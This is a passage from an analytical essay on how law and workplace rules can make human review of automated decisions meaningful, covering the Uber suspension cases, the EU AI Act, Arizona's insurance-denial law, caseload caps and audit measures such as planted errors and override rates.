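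Uber also resisted the order that followed. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to explain two dismissals and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, a drivers' union that backed the case. ADCU is not a neutral source, but the EU agency Eurofound also records the ruling against Uber in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. ADCU says Uber had supplied more detail about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the software.

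A much larger penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The French regulator CNIL, which had passed on complaints from more than 170 drivers, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent suspensions for low ratings. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human review and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The fine concerned the absence of a reviewer, so it does not settle how much a reviewer must do.

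The Dutch Data Protection Authority drew on research, court decisions and its own staff's experience for its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The regulator warns that time constraints or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision, according to Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*. In the final version, released in July 2025, it expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A claims reviewer could not consider all those factors in 23 seconds.

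In 2023, the EU's highest court weakened the defence that a person approved a decision. It ruled that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, can itself be an automated decision if a lender's final choice depends heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read this as applying even when the person making the final choice has real power to decide. If an insurer's reviewers accept nearly every automated recommendation, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. But SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, and a court might rule differently when one company both produces and reviews the recommendation.

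### Who must do what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone complains. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, hiring and credit scoring. The rules divide responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Main oversight duty | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
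| Automation bias | Enable those people to remain aware of it | Not mentioned |
| Control over workload | Little or none | Sets caseloads and staffing |

The last two rows show the gap that Laux and Ruschemeier identify. Research links automation bias to workload and working conditions as well as to software design, but the Act names the bias only in the duties of the provider, which usually doesn't control workload or working conditions. A provider could warn about overreliance on every screen while its customer raised the caseload to 1,000 files a day.

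Laux and Ruschemeier propose closing the gap by reading the two articles together. They argue that if lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary support" that deployers owe their staff should include help resisting it, at least where deployers control its causes. They call this reading plausible but not certain. If a court adopted it, lawyers could argue that support includes enough time for review, but neither article specifies a number of minutes or cases.

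The provider's duty is weak too, because providers may treat it as merely a duty to issue a notice. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should demand measures that work, but proving that a measure failed would be difficult. One wrong approval rarely shows bias, and in cases about fairness people may disagree about the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

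Some software will be exempt from these duties. A provider can judge for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a person's assessment. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that such support is harmless. The list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but does not expressly mention claims, so a private insurer might argue that its claims software is not covered.

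None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect that July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be.

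### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a claim or a request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must also "exercise independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

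The original bill would have banned the use of AI to deny such claims, but the Arizona Legislature rewrote it, and the enacted text does not mention AI. The enacted version is broader in one respect because it also prevents a doctor from relying solely on a nurse's draft or a simple list of codes. Cigna's argument that its PxDx system is not AI would therefore make no difference.

Signing 50 denials as a batch without opening a file would be hard to reconcile with the word "individually". But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. A doctor who glances at each patient's diagnosis before accepting the software's recommendation could claim not to have relied on it *solely*. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that also counts as independent medical judgment.

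The law may also leave blame with the medical director. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175* explains that the director already had to sign denials of advance approval and was already responsible for them. The new text bars the insurer from issuing a denial until the director has reviewed it, but does not specify how much time the insurer must provide. Legislative budget staff could not estimate the cost in advance, which is unsurprising because the length of a review is not specified.

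Data on denials might help regulators detect hasty reviews. In March 2026 Arizona lawmakers were considering a bill that would require insurers to report such data, according to the Arizona Medical Association's *Arizona Legislature Advances Insurance Reforms on Prior Authorization and Claims Denials* (2026). Besides the number of denials, regulators would also need to know how many doctors reviewed them and how many hours those doctors worked.

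### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight is itself a problem. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and criticized them for assuming that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, though experiments give little reason to expect this. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt. For example, an official who might have struggled to defend buying software that gives welfare claimants a risk score can say that a caseworker makes the final decision. If the score turns out to be wrong, the official can blame the caseworker, whose name is on the decision.

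Uber's defence shows how this could work. The company cited its Risk team to argue that the rules on automated decisions did not apply. The district court agreed, and the drivers needed two more years to overturn the ruling. People with less money or without a union might never have appealed.

But the same case supports a reply to Green. The drivers won because the law required more than a token human role, and the penalties fell on Uber, not on its employees in Kraków. If lawmakers had abandoned human review as hopeless, the court would have had no standard for calling Uber's review symbolic. Human review can also serve purposes other than catching errors. A driver accused of taking a detour to inflate a fare may want to explain to a person that a road was closed.

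Defenders of oversight can add that people with enough time sometimes outperform a machine, as in the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues. Green can accept this, since he wants agencies to prove that their form of oversight works before they use it. The two sides then disagree about who should have the burden of proof. Green puts it on the agency, which seems right when the agency relies on oversight to justify a risky system.

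An agency can turn his remedy, a public approval process, into a formality too. It might test oversight with volunteers who have ten minutes per case, win approval, and then give its staff one minute per case. To prevent this, the approval would have to specify the caseload used in the test and lapse if the agency exceeded it.

### A minimum delay

The simplest way to protect review time is to make the system wait. Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers have suggested slowing the pace of decisions, among other measures, to reduce bias in American courts.

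In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not specify how long that judgment takes.

Viteznik derives the five seconds from two kinds of research. Drivers taking over from an automated car need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the traffic, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. In studies of combat identification, delays of around ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. Five seconds falls between the lower and upper limits.

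Neither comparison is close. Understanding a road is easier than checking whether a radio signal comes from the ship in a satellite photograph, which is one of the checks Viteznik considers necessary. The ten-second finding concerns out-of-date positions, so it shows the harm from old information rather than from taking time to think. She also says the Patriot operator in the 2003 Tornado case had less than ten seconds, whereas the British board of inquiry put the whole decision at about a minute. She acknowledges that the case does not prove five seconds would have prevented the deaths.

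Her proposal would slow the military somewhat, and an opponent without a similar rule could gain an advantage. She therefore excludes defences against incoming rockets and shells, and lets commanders waive the delay for operational reasons. The waiver is the easiest way around the rule, since a commander in a hurry could describe most attacks as urgent. An operator could also look away during the five-second delay.

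There are no trial results for the rule, but it would probably have changed little in the targeting cases already described. The officer who used Lavender reported spending 20 seconds on each target, four times the proposed minimum. At Minab, spending five more seconds on the same wrong label would not have shown that the site was a school.

A longer delay could have more effect in an office. If software locked the "accept" button for a minute after a file opened, a claims reviewer with 6.5 usable hours a day could approve at most 390 files, and the insurer would have to cut the caseload or hire more reviewers. But if the clock kept running for files in the background, a reviewer could open ten at once and spend six seconds on each.

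### A cap on cases

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reporter Walt Bogdanich revealed that overworked American laboratory technicians, some paid by the slide, were missing signs of cancer in cervical smears. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and regulations in 1992 set a limit, still in force, of 100 slides per person in 24 hours.

The regulations include several safeguards against evading the slide limit. A full quota of 100 slides must take at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may do no more than 50. The limit applies to a person's total work across all laboratories. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it every six months. The provision most relevant to review time makes 100 slides an absolute maximum and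 forbids employers to use it as a performance target.

Under the cap, a laboratory with more slides must pay for more screeners or make patients wait. Laboratories can evade it by recording more hours than screeners worked, or by pressing every screener towards 100 slides without writing the target down. Its effect on missed cancers is hard to isolate because it applied across the country and took effect alongside other new quality rules.

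Computers then made it unclear what a slide was. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an imaging system that picks out 22 areas of each slide for a person to examine. If those areas look normal, the person need not search the rest. The FDA explained in 2010 how to count the work:

- a slide on which the person examines only the selected areas counts as half a slide;
- a full manual examination counts as one;
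- a slide that gets both counts as one and a half.

If every slide needed only the first kind of review, a screener could examine 200 a day at 2.4 minutes each. If 30% also needed a full examination, the average slide would count as 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8, and the daily maximum would fall to 125.

The limit therefore stayed at 100, but the number of patients per screener could double. That is reasonable only if checking the selected areas takes half the effort. In 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues reported from a small study that raising workloads above 100 slides a day on the imaging system significantly reduced screening accuracy. The American Society of Cytopathology later advised laboratories to average no more than 70 a day under the FDA's method of counting.

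An insurer that capped its reviewers' workload would face the same problem after buying software that summarises files. If it counted a summarised file as a tenth of an ordinary one, it could keep a strict cap and still leave reviewers only 23 seconds for each summarised file. Someone other than the vendor or the operations manager should decide how much a summarised file counts, preferably by measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch.

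### Staffing tied to volume

Under a cap, a reviewer stops at a set limit, but the unread files may pile up. A staffing rule requires the employer to add staff as the number of cases rises. To check files fully, the insurer would need about one reviewer for every 48 files a day.

The best outcome data come from nursing, not from the review of automated decisions. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night on many hospital wards. In a 2021 study in *The Lancet*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues compared 27 hospitals under the rule with 28 others. The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11% at the hospitals under the rule and did not change significantly at the others. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

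The hospitals weren't chosen at random, and nurses do far more than check things. An insurer also has less reason than a public health system to expect savings, because patients bear much of the cost of a wrongful refusal. An insurer could evade the rule by counting trainees and managers as reviewers, or by averaging workloads over a month so that quiet days offset overloaded ones. Rules that apply to each shift and count only people actually reviewing files would be harder to evade.

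### Full review of selected cases

If hiring more reviewers is too expensive, an institution can reserve its reviewers' time for the cases most likely to be wrong. Under the invented detection curve, this catches more errors than a glance at every case if the selection is good enough. But errors in the unselected cases go through unchecked, and the law may not allow that. A European insurer that let software refuse some claims without review would probably be making solely automated decisions under Article 22. Arizona requires an individual review of each denial on medical grounds.

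Arizona's rule covers only denials, so an insurer can still usefully limit human review to the cases its software recommends refusing. Suppose the software recommends refusing 5% of the insurer's 6,000 daily cases. If the insurer paid the rest automatically, its six reviewers could spend 468 seconds on each of the 300 proposed refusals, almost enough for a full check. They would miss improper payments, but no patient would lose treatment because a reviewer approved a denial too quickly.

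The insurer could evade the purpose of such a rule by having the software repeatedly ask for more documents, so that patients gave up before any denial occurred. In a system that selects cases for review by risk, managers could raise the threshold whenever reviewers fell behind. A random sample of the unselected cases helps detect both kinds of evasion.

The same regulations also require a second review of at least 10% of the cervical screening slides first judged normal, including some from women at higher risk. A random 10% sample can directly catch only about a tenth of the missed abnormalities, so it is more useful for estimating how often abnormalities are missed than for catching them.

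### Records that would show a real review

Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes health insurers' reviewers approving software recommendations in batches, after which the system records a name and a time stamp. Her article comes from the vendor CureIS Healthcare, and she gives no count of how often this happens. But she is right that an investigator also needs the data, the rules and the recommendation as they stood when the reviewer approved it. Without them, a careful reviewer could look negligent for missing a document that arrived after the approval.

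#### The spread of review times

The full list of review times is more useful than an average. If reviewers spend as long on two-page files as on 60-page ones, they probably aren't reading either kind to the end. Records of which documents they opened would provide further evidence.

Time stamps can also be misleading, because a person may use another machine to do the reading. McClune cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to grade AI answers. Their recorded times might have looked normal.

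#### Override rates

An override rate combines two numbers that an investigator would rather have separately:

override rate = (e × c) + ((1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who checks each one fully catches 88% of the errors and rejects 0.5% of the correct outputs. That reviewer's override rate is about 2.3%. A reviewer who rejects 23 of every 1,000 outputs at random has the same rate but catches almost none of the errors.

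Reviewers who spend 23.4 seconds per file, catch 9.5% of errors and never reject a correct output would override about 0.2% of recommendations. A rate that low may also result from extra paperwork for rejections, such as the explanations that the Home Office reportedly requires.

#### Planted errors

An insurer can measure the missing value, c, by planting errors. If it planted 20 over a month, a reviewer working at 117 seconds per file would catch about 11 of them under the invented curve, while one working at 23.4 seconds would catch about two. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. Distinguishing a 50% catch rate from a 60% one would take several hundred planted errors, so insurers should not base bonuses on small tests. The insurer would also need to remove the false files before they affected a real patient.

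American cervical screeners take an official test in which they have up to two hours to examine ten slides, or 12 minutes per slide. At the legal maximum workload, they have 4.8 minutes per slide. They also know when they are being tested. A good score therefore shows that they can recognise abnormal cells, but not that they would find them late in an ordinary working day.

#### Penalties for slowing down

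Personnel records can show whether reviewers were free to take more time. An investigator could compare pay, appraisals and dismissals for the slowest fifth of reviewers with those for everyone else, after allowing for the difficulty of their cases and the quality of their work. A productivity score like Cigna's for doctors would be relevant, together with evidence of how managers used it.

Requests for more time are also useful evidence. If reviewers held 200 files last month and managers released all 200 without anyone reading them, the reviewers' right to hold a file had no effect in practice. If no requests or complaints are on record, an investigator could interview former reviewers, who no longer depend on the employer for their pay, and check their accounts against the records of reviewers who slowed down.
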